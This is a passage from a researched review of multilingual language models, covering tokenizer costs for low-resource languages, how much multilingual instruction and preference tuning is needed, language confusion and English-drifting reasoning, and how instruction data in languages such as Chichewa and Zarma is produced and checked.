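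In the simulation, a conversation overflows a 128,000-token context window at turn 19 in French and turn 26 in English. With o200k's premium for Odia, it would overflow at turn 6. The simulation excludes prompt caching, which lets companies charge less for text they have already processed. Caching would reduce the bills in both languages but would not fit more text in the window.

### Fewer tokens and better answers

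A low premium does not show that a model is good at a language. Since the premium is a ratio, it also falls when the tokenizer gets worse at English. An older tokenizer, Sarvam-1, has a Marathi premium of only 1.07, partly because it needs 17% more tokens than GPT-4o for English. In one of Serval's experiments, the French premium fell to 0.75 as French displaced English in the training sample, because English text then needed more tokens.

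It is unclear whether a real drop in tokens improves answers. Serval cites a study of 16 African languages in which accuracy was lower where words were split into more tokens. But when a language has little text, its words tend to be split into more pieces and models tend to be poorly trained on it, so the splitting may not cause the errors. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, cite conflicting results, including careful experiments in English that found no relation between token counts and performance. If a developer adds thousands of Odia tokens to the vocabulary without adding Odia text to pretraining, Odia becomes cheaper to process, but the model has no new Odia to learn from.

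### Making the costs more equal

The obvious remedy is to give neglected languages a larger share of the tokenizer's training sample. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000-token vocabularies on French and English, varying only the proportions. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it further to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A quarter of the sample is therefore enough for one language, but a tokenizer for 200 languages cannot give each of them that much.

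Equal shares of training text and vocabulary would not remove every difference either. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for a single language, covering 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed many more tokens than others to express the same content. Enlarging every vocabulary equally did not solve this. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language helped, and so did allowing tokens to run across spaces. Most tokenizers forbid this, so "of the" takes at least two tokens, and languages that use many short words are at a disadvantage.

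In *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026), Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam combined a more balanced sample with tokens that cross spaces. When their list had 200,019 tokens, the same number as o200k's, their tokenizer needed fewer tokens than o200k for 161 of 204 languages, including English. With 524,288 tokens on the list, it needed fewer for every language except German. But a longer list requires more memory and computation, because the model computes a probability for every token on the list at each step.

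When a tokenizer's vocabulary size is fixed, making it more efficient for some languages makes it less efficient for others. When the team added training text for 44 languages in which their tokenizer still lagged behind o200k, it overtook o200k in 33 of them but fell behind in 8 other languages, including Greek, Korean and Polish. Its advantage in the languages of India also shrank. The team has not yet evaluated a model trained with these tokenizers, so the results cover token counts only.

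Another approach, *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025), changes the merging rule. Before each merge, it identifies the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content, then merges the most frequent pair in that language's text rather than in the whole sample. In the maize example, *chimanga* would get the next merge as soon as it took more tokens than "maize". Across 30 languages, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all languages need the same number of tokens, fell from 0.064 to 0.007, while the total number of tokens hardly changed.

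To check for side effects, Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models to compare an ordinary tokenizer with a compromise version of theirs, in which half the merges follow the ordinary rule. Accuracy with the compromise version was slightly higher in 14 languages and slightly lower in 6, mostly within the margin of error. This is less reassuring than it seems because the ordinary model did no better than guessing in Bengali and Tamil, so the tests could hardly have detected any harm in those languages.

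Neither remedy can be applied to a model that already exists, because its parameters are tied to its list of tokens. Developers can add tokens afterwards, but the gains so far are small. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese model, and the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) tried a narrower fix on a small Llama model. They gave single tokens to characters that had been split into several pieces, and calculated each new token's starting representation from the old pieces, without retraining. In 12 languages, the model's internal representation of a sentence often stayed similar, but they did not test whether its answers stayed as good.

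Companies could also stop charging by the token. Charging by the character or byte would not be enough, since Petrov and colleagues found more than fourfold differences between languages in those units too. Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 3.94 times as many bytes as English. Câmara, whose company is developing such a pricing model, proposes charging for a licence, installed capacity or each completed task. A fixed price per task would remove the surcharge for the user, but the provider would still pay for the extra computation and would probably spread the cost over all its customers. The Odia speaker would still wait longer for an answer and run out of context window sooner, which only a better tokenizer can fix.

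## How much does multilingual instruction tuning change, and how little is enough?

Instruction tuning takes little data, and a few dozen examples in other languages can improve a model's answers in many languages. But this works only for languages the model already knows fairly well from pretraining, which leaves out many low-resource ones.

### What the tuning step trains

For each pair of a request x and a good answer y, training lowers the sum

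−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

over the tokens of the answer. The pretraining sum has the same form but covers every token of the text. Here the model reads the request without having to predict it. If a pair consists of the farmer's question about maize and a sensible reply in Chichewa, training makes that reply more probable after that question, and similar replies more probable after similar questions.

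A few thousand instruction-response pairs can teach a model to answer a question instead of following it with another question, to reply in the language of the question, and to write at a certain length and in a certain tone. They contain too little text to teach it much vocabulary or many facts.

### From English tasks to other languages

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, showed that tuning a model in English also improves it in other languages. They tuned BLOOM, an open model with up to 176 billion parameters that was pretrained on 46 languages, and Google's mT5, which was pretrained on 101. The tuned versions are called BLOOMZ and mT0. They trained some versions only on English tasks, such as summarising a text or answering questions about it, and others on tasks in 46 languages with the instructions still in English.

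Before tuning, BLOOM did little better than guessing on new kinds of task. Tuning it on English tasks raised its score for completing sentences in other languages by more than half, and tuning it on the 46-language collection raised the score further. That collection also contained more kinds of task, so the extra languages may explain only part of the further gain.

The language of the instructions also affected accuracy. In one test, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores 33%. Across languages, BLOOMZ scored about 53% with English instructions but only 40% with instructions that people had translated into the test language. Adding machine-translated instructions to the tuning data raised accuracy with translated instructions to 44% but lowered it with English ones to 49%.

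Tuning can also teach unwanted habits, such as stopping too soon. Most of the tuning tasks involved single sentences, and BLOOMZ wrote computer programs with 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's. Preventing the model from ending its answers early raised its score on a translation task by 9 points.

### Forty examples

BLOOMZ was tuned on 13 billion tokens. Later work found that a thousand good examples could be enough to tune an English chatbot. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked how many of the tuning examples need to be in languages other than English.

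The study used PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on text in hundreds of languages, and 4,640 open-ended requests (one asked how to keep a dog hydrated) with answers. Google Translate converted both from English into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili, making twelve parallel sets including the English one.

In each language, they compared every model with a copy of PaLM 2-S tuned on all 4,640 examples in that language. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the two models' answers to 617 new requests, comparing each pair once in each order. A model earned 1 point for winning both times, half a point for winning once, and nothing for losing both times. The score is the average as a percentage, so 50 means the two models were judged equally good.

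Models tuned in a single language could follow requests in the others. The Hindi model had the lowest average score but scored over 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages, and the English model had the highest average. When the researchers replaced 1% of the English examples with 40 examples spread over the other 11 languages, fewer than four per language, scores in those languages rose substantially. When they divided the 4,640 examples equally among all twelve languages, the model did about as well as the single-language models or better in 8 of the 12, with a twelfth as many examples in each.

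A small amount of multilingual data also helped in languages that were absent from the tuning data. The researchers tuned models on Arabic, English, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili, and tested them in the other six languages. Replacing 1% of the English examples with examples in the other tuning languages again raised the scores. With the total number of examples fixed, the average score in unseen languages came close to 50 with three or four tuning languages and then seemed to level off.

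### English-centred models and the cost of tuning

PaLM 2 was multilingual from the start. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, worked instead with versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Falcon, which were pretrained mostly on English text. They began with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of the tuned models' answers from 1 to 6, and answers in the wrong language automatically got a 1.

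In languages that were well or moderately represented in pretraining, the ratings of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose sharply with the first added language and levelled off at three languages in total. The 70-billion-parameter version usually needed only two. The researchers concluded that two or three tuning languages are necessary and sufficient for conversation. But extra languages brought no consistent gain on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, or on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

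This suggests that the models mainly learned to answer in the language of the question. Shaham and colleagues' models did this whichever single language they were tuned in, probably because PaLM 2 was pretrained on many languages. That would explain why a second tuning language was essential for Llama 2 but only helpful for PaLM 2.

In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 52,000 English examples into eight languages. They then compared tuning a separate model for each language with tuning one model on all the data, using the same total computation for both. With LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged, separate tuning was clearly ahead in only two of 30 combinations of language and model. When they retrained all the parameters instead, the results were mixed.

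They also tried two options that needed a ninth as much training. A model tuned only in English did acceptably in French and Spanish but usually very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. A model tuned on a mixed sample of the same size was much more reliable, and sometimes matched the separate models. For a developer with a small budget, then, translated examples in several languages are a better choice than more English ones.

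### What the small numbers depend on

Shaham and colleagues chose their twelve languages from the 50 with the most documents in PaLM 2's pretraining text. Even Swahili is among those 50. Their experiments therefore did not test the hundreds of languages with fewer documents.

The scoring could also hide poor writing. A score of 50 in Swahili means that a model is as good as PaLM 2-S tuned in Swahili, so the score would still be 50 if both wrote it poorly. Native speakers rated the single-language models highly, but they rated them only in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew. The researchers also checked the judge against people only in those four languages, and it agreed with them 75% to 80% of the time. Because both the training examples and the test requests came from Google Translate, the models might also do worse on questions that Swahili speakers write themselves.

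Shaham and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.22, between a language's share of the pretraining text and how well tuning in that language carried over to others. Developers therefore have some freedom in choosing the language of the tuning examples, though the finding doesn't show that a model can answer well in a language it has barely seen.

Kew and colleagues tested Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which probably appear only in small, accidental amounts in Llama 2's pretraining text. After multilingual tuning, language-identification software often labelled the model's answers as being in the right language, but when the researchers read them, they found them "mostly nonsensical". The languages that improved had at least about 200 million tokens in pretraining, or 0.01% of the total. The 70-billion-parameter model did noticeably better in the three weakest languages, though still poorly.

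These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that tuning only shows it which format to use. Kew and colleagues add that the format includes the language of the answer.

*How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?* (Ji and Chen, 2024) provides the best evidence for using many more languages. Ji and Chen tuned a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM 52 times, adding one language each time, and tested it on everyday reasoning. On two of the three tests, the average score kept rising well beyond a handful of languages, though the gains shrank. Scores in Estonian, Italian and Thai, which BLOOM's developers had not deliberately included in pretraining, improved once those languages were added to the tuning data, but scores in Turkish did not. The score in Quechua, which was in neither the pretraining nor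 the tuning data, stayed about the same as before tuning.

Part of the disagreement with Shaham and colleagues probably comes from the amount of data. They kept the number of examples fixed, while each new language in Ji and Chen's experiment added about 65,000. That may be enough text to teach a model a little of the language itself, as a little continued pretraining would. The tests also differ, since choosing between two endings of a story takes less command of a language than writing an answer. Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with Thai, though BLOOM had been trained on only about 20 million tokens of it. Tuning improved the model's score on the sentence test, but they could not rule out that a model can beat guessing on it with little understanding of the language.

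A few dozen examples could teach a model to answer the farmer in Chichewa rather than English. Whether the answer made sense would depend on how much Chichewa the model had learned in pretraining.

Current models also overstate how many languages they support. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) used 20 prompts to ask models which languages they support. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each named 187 in total, but language-identification software confirmed only 134 for GPT-5.4 and 140 for Claude. A model may still write a confirmed language badly, as Llama 2 did Icelandic. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), most of the frontier models did very poorly when translating through African and South American languages.

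### Answers in the wrong language

Even a good reply can be useless to the person who asked if it is in the wrong language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models reply in the wrong language, using 15 fairly large languages. A response passed the main test only if every line was in the language of the request. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 passed 46% of the time on average and never in Korean. Llama 3.1, released a few months later, passed 99% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o.

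English-heavy tuning had caused much of the trouble. On six languages, Llama 3 passed 95% of the time before instruction tuning and 12% after. To test this explanation, the researchers tuned Cohere's Command R, starting from the version that had only been pretrained. The right-hand column of the table counts only responses that passed the line test and were in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

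| Tuning | Every line in the right language | No stray English words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| English instructions | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| English instructions and preferences | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Instructions, 10% in other languages | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Instructions and preferences, both multilingual | 98.9% | 93.4% |

Making one tenth of the instruction data multilingual almost eliminated lines in the wrong language, but stray English words remained. Preference tuning made these words more common.

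The stray words appear because a model picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, and it can pick an English one when several are about equally likely. In a small sample of Chinese answers from Command R, the model had an average of 3.6 candidates at the points where it switched to English, and 1.6 elsewhere. The next word is likely to be harder to predict in a language the model handles poorly, so stray words may be more common in low-resource languages, but the test didn't include any.

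Models were also less reliable at using the right language when an English request asked for an answer in another language. GPT-4o passed the line test on 82% of long, complicated requests of this kind and on over 97% of simpler ones. Command R did no better at this with multilingual tuning than with English tuning, perhaps because the model mainly has to follow an English instruction such as "Reply in French".

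Developers can also correct the language while the model is answering. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes the language-specific part of a model's internal representation and uses it to steer the model towards the language the user wants. The software must first identify that language. Many people mix two languages in one message, and *OLA* (2026) addresses the errors that occur when a model has to infer the right one from context.

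### Preference tuning across languages

Preference tuning needs ranked pairs of answers, which practically don't exist in many languages. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) created such pairs automatically for the 23 languages of Aya 23, a Cohere model with 8 billion parameters. For each request, one model answered directly in the language. Another answered in English, and software translated its answer. A reward model, which scores answers, ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so the training steered Aya 23 away from the stilted style of machine translation.

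GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned model's answers with the original's. In languages absent from the preference data, the tuned model won 46.3% of comparisons after training on English preferences only, and up to 54.9% after training on five languages. The judge could also declare a tie, and even at 46.3% the tuned model won more often than it lost. Averaged over the 23 languages, the tuned model won 54.4% of comparisons when it wrote new answers during training for the reward model to score, and 43.8% when it learned from a fixed set of preference pairs.

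The right ranking may depend on how well the model already writes in the language. *CM-Align* (2025) describes an earlier method that reverses Dang and colleagues' ranking by preferring the model's own translation of its English answer to its direct answer. That makes sense for a language the model writes badly, but Dang and colleagues' model wrote well in all 23 languages. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) describes another method that always prefers an answer in the user's language to one in English, which trains the choice of language more than the quality of the answer.

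Recent work tries to use even less preference data. For *CroCo* (2026), researchers tuned two models in 14 European languages with a single reward model trained on English. They suggest this works because translation errors affect both answers in a pair, so the difference between their scores is still informative. All 14 languages use the Latin alphabet, and most have plenty of text. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) treats each language as a separate task and trains a model to adapt quickly to a new one. When a language had few preference examples, this beat the standard methods on models of 270 million and 7 billion parameters.

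### Reasoning that drifts into English

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train this with reinforcement learning on problems with known solutions. The model makes several attempts, a program checks the final answers but not the language of the reasoning, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If the model succeeds more often when it reasons in English, it gradually shifts to reasoning in English.

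*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small Llama and Qwen models in this way on school mathematics problems in five languages. The table shows how much of the output was still in the language of the problem after training, and how many percentage points of accuracy the model gained.

| Language | Llama 3.2 3B: words in the language | Llama: accuracy gain | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: words in the language | Qwen: accuracy gain |
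|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 94.1% | 7.4 | 92.9% | 1.3 |
| Japanese | 96.4% | 6.6 | 95.8% | 7.5 |
| Korean | 82.4% | 14.5 | 94.3% | 3.5 |
| Thai | 84.1% | 16.3 | 8.3% | 31.7 |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 17.1 | 99.3% | 4.9 |

Llama switched from Ukrainian to English and Qwen from Thai to English, and those were the languages in which each model improved most. But Llama improved almost as much in Thai without switching, so large gains did not depend on using English. Harder problems made switching more likely. Adding some to Qwen's Korean training reduced the share of Korean words from 94% to 14.5%. An extra reward for staying in the language prevented almost all of the switching in Ukrainian, but reduced accuracy somewhat.

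For many users, having the model reason in English may be a worthwhile tradeoff, since it can still give the final answer in their language. But a farmer who reads only Chichewa could not check whether the model had assumed the right rainy season. The model may also lose a local term when it restates the question in English, or overlook information that appeared in its training data only in the local language. Simply telling the model to reason in the user's language is a poor solution because it lowers accuracy, as *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found.

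*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that carefully mixing the tuning data can avoid most of that downside. The team at Cohere used Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that covers more than 70 languages. They combined a large amount of English reasoning, a small amount of reasoning translated into 44 other languages, and ordinary multilingual requests and answers without reasoning.

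The ordinary multilingual examples had a surprisingly large effect. The model was tested on school mathematics in languages for which it had no reasoning examples. When trained without the ordinary examples, it reasoned in the language of the question 46% of the time and got 49% of the answers right. When they made up 10% of the training data, those figures rose to 89% and 67%. The best share was around 20% to 30%, and at about 40% the model began to skip the reasoning altogether.

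Adding more languages to the reasoning data also helped the languages left out of it. On mathematics questions in those left-out languages, the rate of reasoning in the question's language rose from 14% with one language besides English in the data to 35% with two and 60% with ten. Accuracy in the languages already covered stayed about the same, so the curse of multilinguality did not appear here. On a test of following detailed instructions, though, the rate of reasoning in the question's language rose only from 10% to 16%.

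The final model reasoned in the language of the question more than 93% of the time on all six tests, which together covered 60 languages. On five of the tests, its accuracy outside English was at most about three points below that of a counterpart that reasoned in English. On the sixth, which had harder mathematics problems, up to competition level, it scored 11.1% and the counterpart scored 18.6%. In the 15 languages with the least web text, which include Zulu and Shona but not Chichewa, the model still reasoned in the language of the question 94.5% of the time.

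However, the "unseen" languages in these experiments were left out of only the reasoning data. They still appeared in the ordinary tuning examples, and Tiny Aya's developers had built it to support them. The researchers also relied on automatic scoring and did not ask native speakers to judge the reasoning. The gap between languages remained large even for the twin that reasoned in English, which scored 92.8% on English questions in the school mathematics test and an average of 70.8% in the other languages.

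## Where do instructions in low-resource languages come from, and how good are they?

Fluent speakers wrote only a small share of the instruction pairs in low-resource languages. Translation software and other models produced most of the rest, and these tools tend to make the most mistakes in the languages with the fewest human-written pairs.

### Pairs that volunteers wrote

The main human-written source is still the Aya Dataset, which Cohere's research lab released in 2024. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Dataset* that 2,997 volunteers in 119 countries registered for the project, which collected pairs of requests and answers for eight months. On its website, volunteers wrote new pairs, edited existing ones and rated one another's work. They earned two points for a new pair and up to three for an edit, and a leaderboard displayed the totals. Halfway through, the organisers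 added a quality score and urged people to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs.

The volunteers produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, 31 of them low-resource. About two thirds of the pairs were new and the rest were edits. Malagasy has 14,597 pairs and Kurdish has 79. Zamir and colleagues count 688 in Chichewa. Those might be enough to teach a model the format of a good answer, but they cover few subjects.

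One volunteer wrote and edited all the Zulu data, and another all the Sindhi data. In 12 languages, five or fewer people produced everything. A model tuned on such data can pick up one person's vocabulary, interests and mistakes. One volunteer made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic but misunderstood the task, entering the start of a passage as the request and the rest as the answer. Pairs like these train a model to continue text instead of answering requests.

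Volunteers had registered for 134 languages and dialects, but the organisers dropped any language with fewer than 50 pairs. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started strongly but withdrew because of the civil war in Myanmar. Wolof was not on the original list, but its speakers contributed enough to get it into the dataset. Wolof was still left out of the Aya models because too little data had arrived in time, according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026). Developers spend little on unpaid volunteers but can't require them to write more pairs in the languages where they are most needed.

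This method lets people write about what they know. Igbo speakers explained how to celebrate the new yam festival, and Telugu speakers added as many poems as they could find in the Sathakam form, which Telugu schools teach. When volunteers voted on samples from different sources, they approved of an average of 81% of the project's own new pairs, but only 50% of the pairs from xP3, the earlier collection behind BLOOMZ. The voters belonged to the same project as the writers, so they may have been generous.

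### What translation breaks

To produce more pairs than volunteers could write by hand, the same project built the Aya Collection, which has 513 million pairs in 114 languages. Some came from templates. For a dataset of news articles with topic labels, for example, a fluent speaker writes a request such as "What is this article about?" once, and a program combines it with every article and label. This takes little work and the request is fluent, but thousands of pairs share the same wording. Templates also require a labelled dataset, which many low-resource languages lack.

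The rest of the collection is machine-translated. Singh and colleagues translated 19 datasets into 101 languages with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. They discarded the output for Minangkabau in Arabic script and for Arabic in Latin script after finding serious errors. Some sentences are mistranslated even in a widely spoken language like Spanish. In one English request to identify which is a species of fish, "bleak" or "weary", the two words were translated into Spanish as "discouraged" and "tired".

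Translation software is especially unreliable when a task depends on the form of the words. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EUROALPACA*, studied this problem in a cleaned version of Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 English instruction-response pairs that Stanford researchers generated with GPT-3.5. Developers have translated Alpaca many times. The table shows three examples from the paper.

| English request and answer | Direct translation | Repaired version |
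|---|---|---|
| Words that rhyme with "cat": bat, rat, hat | German: words that rhyme with *Katze*: *Fledermaus*, *Ratte*, *Hut* | Words that rhyme with *Haus*: *Maus*, *Applaus*, *hinaus* |
| A five-letter word that begins with d and ends with s: dress | Spanish: *vestido* | *dosis* |
| Correct the grammar of "You was late to the party" | French: correct *Tu étais en retard à la fête*, which has no mistake | Correct *Tu était en retard à la fête* |

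A model trained on the middle column learns to ignore what the user asked for. Sant and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 to sort the 51,760 examples. It classified 54% as ready for translation software. Another 25% contained parts that had to stay unchanged, such as computer code or the labels "true" and "false". The remaining 21% needed a new example in the target language, most often because they concerned English grammar or spelling. For each of 50 European languages, Gemma 4 wrote these new examples and then checked every finished example for consistency.

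To measure the effect, the team tuned four small models separately in each language, then tested them on instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Before tuning, the models followed 30.9% of these instructions on average. Tuning on directly translated data lowered that to 21.7%, while tuning on EuroAlpaca raised it to 34.9%. On another test, however, direct translation made the models' answers more similar to reference answers, so a developer who looked only at similarity would have concluded that the translated data helped.

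All these scores are automatic, and the researchers checked only a small sample of the data by hand. Another weakness is that in 30 of the 50 languages, the test is itself a machine translation that a model adapted to the language. Those 30 include all 14 that the team class as low-resource, among them Faroese and Sardinian. The repairs can also leave a mixture of languages. In one Icelandic example, the sentence the model must complete is still in English.

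An accurately translated answer can still be wrong for the place where people read it. "Plant maize in April or May" is sensible advice in Iowa, but in Malawi the rains usually start around November, so a model trained on a perfect Chichewa translation would learn to tell farmers there the wrong month.

### Real text as the answer

One way to avoid translated answers is to begin with something a person wrote in the language and work out what request it would answer. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2025), in *MURI*, call this method reverse instructions. It has four steps:

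1. Pick a document in the language from Wikipedia or a web collection.
2. Translate it into English.
3. Have a model write an English request that the document would answer, such as "Describe the history of the Al-Azhar Mosque".
4. Translate only the request back, and pair it with the original document.

The model therefore learns to produce text written by people rather than imitate a translation. The method needs no annotators, but it also doesn't involve getting consent from the people who wrote the text. The team used it to create 1.7 million pairs in 194 languages, and adding existing datasets brought the total to 2.2 million pairs in 200 languages. For 33 of the low-resource languages, however, the team found material for fewer than 1,000 pairs each.

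The last translation is the weak point. The team used MADLAD, an open translation model for about 400 languages. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to a human translation, it scored 45.5 from the lowest-resource languages into English but only 28.8 in the other direction. The request, which is the part that users' own words will resemble, is therefore less reliable than the response.

Native speakers rated 100 pairs in each of 13 languages, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The match between request and answer averaged 0.75. The grammar and wording of the requests averaged 0.94, but those of the human-written answers averaged only 0.83 because text taken from web pages includes menus, headers and advertisements. For example, one answer to "What is Clickfunnels?" starts with an unrelated line about a television cartoon. In 12 of the languages, at most 11% of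 the supposed requests were not really requests, compared with 60% in Bavarian, which has no standard spelling and whose dialects the translation software mixed with standard German. Bavarian was also the only one of the 13 languages with little text, so the good average is little evidence of quality in low-resource languages.

Köksal and colleagues also tuned an older Google model, mT5, separately in ten languages, including Lao, Khmer and Scottish Gaelic. They used up to 15,000 pairs from their own reverse-instruction data, from Aya's translations, or from both. On sorting Bible verses by topic, where guessing scores 16.7%, the models scored 36.3% with reverse instructions, 35.1% with Aya's translations and 37.2% with both. In a writing test, a model judge compared the tuned models' answers with answers that people had written, after translation into English. It preferred the tuned model's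 answer 0.7% of the time with reverse instructions and 3.4% with Aya's translations. Authentic text did not make up for a weak base model, and an encyclopedia article may be a poor example of how to answer a question.

### A strong model writes, and another checks

The opposite approach is to have a commercial model write the answers directly in the low-resource language. *InstructLR* (Keita, Diarra and colleagues, 2025) did this for the West African languages Bambara, Fulfulde and Zarma, which has over six million speakers.

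For Zarma, a small model wrote 50,000 questions in French across 20 school and university subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated each question into Zarma and answered it in the same language. Its instructions were to keep scientific terms that have no common equivalent and to respell French loanwords as speakers pronounce them, so that *politique* becomes *politik*. Next, Gemini 2.0 Flash checked each draft using 3,000 clean sentences, 20 grammar rules and bilingual glossaries. It accepted 42,902 drafts, corrected 2,535 and flagged 4,563 that it could not repair.

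Five volunteer native speakers reviewed only the drafts that the checker had corrected or flagged. The researchers estimate that this cost 88% less than having people do all the work. The main problem in the flagged drafts was poor fluency, followed by wrong suffixes and inconsistent tenses. Of the drafts the checker had tried to correct, 78% were already correct. But 86% of the data went in without human review, so the reviewers could not tell how many bad drafts the checker had missed.

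The researchers then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting data. Two native speakers per language compared its answers with those of a copy tuned on MADLAD translations based on the same French questions. They also rated answers from 1 to 5.

| Language | Preferred the InstructLR model | Fluency, translated data | Fluency, InstructLR | Correctness, InstructLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
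| Zarma | 78.4% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Bambara | 83.6% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Fulfulde | 80.8% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

This is the best human evidence for any of the automatic methods in low-resource languages. The result is probably due in part to Gemini being a much stronger system than MADLAD, so it doesn't show that writing answers directly always beats translating them. The test questions also came from the same generated set as the training data. The quality checks covered grammar and fluency but not facts, so if Gemini is wrong about a crop disease, the Zarma model may learn the error. French questions modelled on an American exam reflect a foreign view of what is worth asking.

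### Correcting and selecting

Developers who already have a large translated dataset can try to improve it. In *MIDB*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Huawei had professional linguists correct machine-translated Alpaca pairs in 16 languages, four of which the team counted as low-resource. The linguists made about 36,800 corrections in 485 working days, or roughly 76 per person per day.

Of the corrections, 24.4% fixed translation errors, such as the word "if" translated inside computer code, and 22.9% fixed faults in the English original. More than half adapted the instruction and its answer to local language and culture. In one Japanese example, the answer to a request for three common punctuation marks had listed English ones. This suggests that even perfect translations would still need most of the editing, at least by the linguists' standards.

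Liu and colleagues then trained a model, MIDB, to correct pairs as the linguists had. They used only the 30% of pairs with the heaviest corrections, because lighter corrections mostly concern grammar and layout. MIDB rewrote all 52,000 pairs in every language, and the team tuned new chatbots on the original and rewritten pairs.

Experts compared the chatbots' answers in French, Greek, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Russian without knowing which was which. The chatbot trained on the corrected data won more often than it lost in every language, by margins of 28 to 88 percentage points. On questions about everyday life in five cultures, its accuracy rose from 18.5% to 24.2% in Korean and from 15.0% to 16.9% in Arabic. The best score was only 28.5%, in Spanish. A model judged the answers to these questions against a list that people had compiled.

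The same group then developed M-DaQ, a method for keeping only the best pairs, described in *A Method for Improving Multilingual Quality and Diversity of Instruction Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small model on the linguists' work to score corrected answers higher than the originals. A second program groups the requests by meaning, and M-DaQ takes high-scoring pairs from across the groups. Without the grouping, it might select thousands of good answers to much the same question.

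A chatbot trained on this selection for 150 steps did better than one trained on the full data for 1,500. Its win rate was 60% to 63% across 18 languages when a model was the judge, with larger gains in Tagalog and Malay than in Dutch and Polish. With human experts as judges, the win rate was 80% to 86%, but only in the same six languages as before, all of which Singh and colleagues class as mid- or high-resource. Selection also can't add information that the data lacks. If every Chichewa pair about farming is a translation of American advice, the method can only choose the best-written translation.

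### Who can check the result

The methods that cover the most languages involve the least checking by people who speak them.

| Source | Languages | Origin of the answers | Checks by speakers of low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Dataset | 65 | Volunteers | Volunteers rated one another |
| Aya Collection, translated part | 101 | Existing datasets, machine-translated | Votes on samples |
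| EuroAlpaca | 50 | Alpaca, translated or rewritten by Gemma 4 | No systematic check |
| MURI | 200 | Mostly web pages and Wikipedia | 100 pairs, in Bavarian |
| InstructLR | 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Suspicious drafts and the tuned model's answers |
| MIDB | 16 | Alpaca, translated and then corrected by a model | Linguists wrote the corrections used in training |
| M-DaQ | 18 | A selection from translated Alpaca | None reported for the tuned model |

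Aya's volunteers offer the best cultural fit, and probably the best fluency in languages that had several volunteers. MURI's answers are also authentic, but its requests are worse for smaller languages. InstructLR can produce 50,000 fairly fluent pairs in a language that has hardly any, but their subject matter is French and Western.

All the automatic methods are circular, because a model that writes, translates or judges training data in a language must already be competent in that language. Keita and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if some existing model can write passable text in the language, since the drafts would otherwise be nonsense. Sant and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for Gemma 4 in languages such as Latgalian and Friulian. Using a second model as a checker helps only if it has information that the first lacks. Two Gemini models may well make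 the same mistake about a Zarma suffix, which is why grammar rules and clean sentences from outside the models matter.

This circularity also affects evaluation. Zhao and colleagues warn that general-purpose models are unreliable judges of data in many languages, yet they rely on one for the 12 languages without human ratings. In both their results and MIDB's, human ratings showed a larger improvement than the model judge's ratings did. MIDB's reviewers noticed a more natural tone and local expressions in answers that the model often scored as ties. The languages in these comparisons have plenty of text. In a language with little text for the model to learn from, it could just as easily rate fluent-looking nonsense as a good answer.

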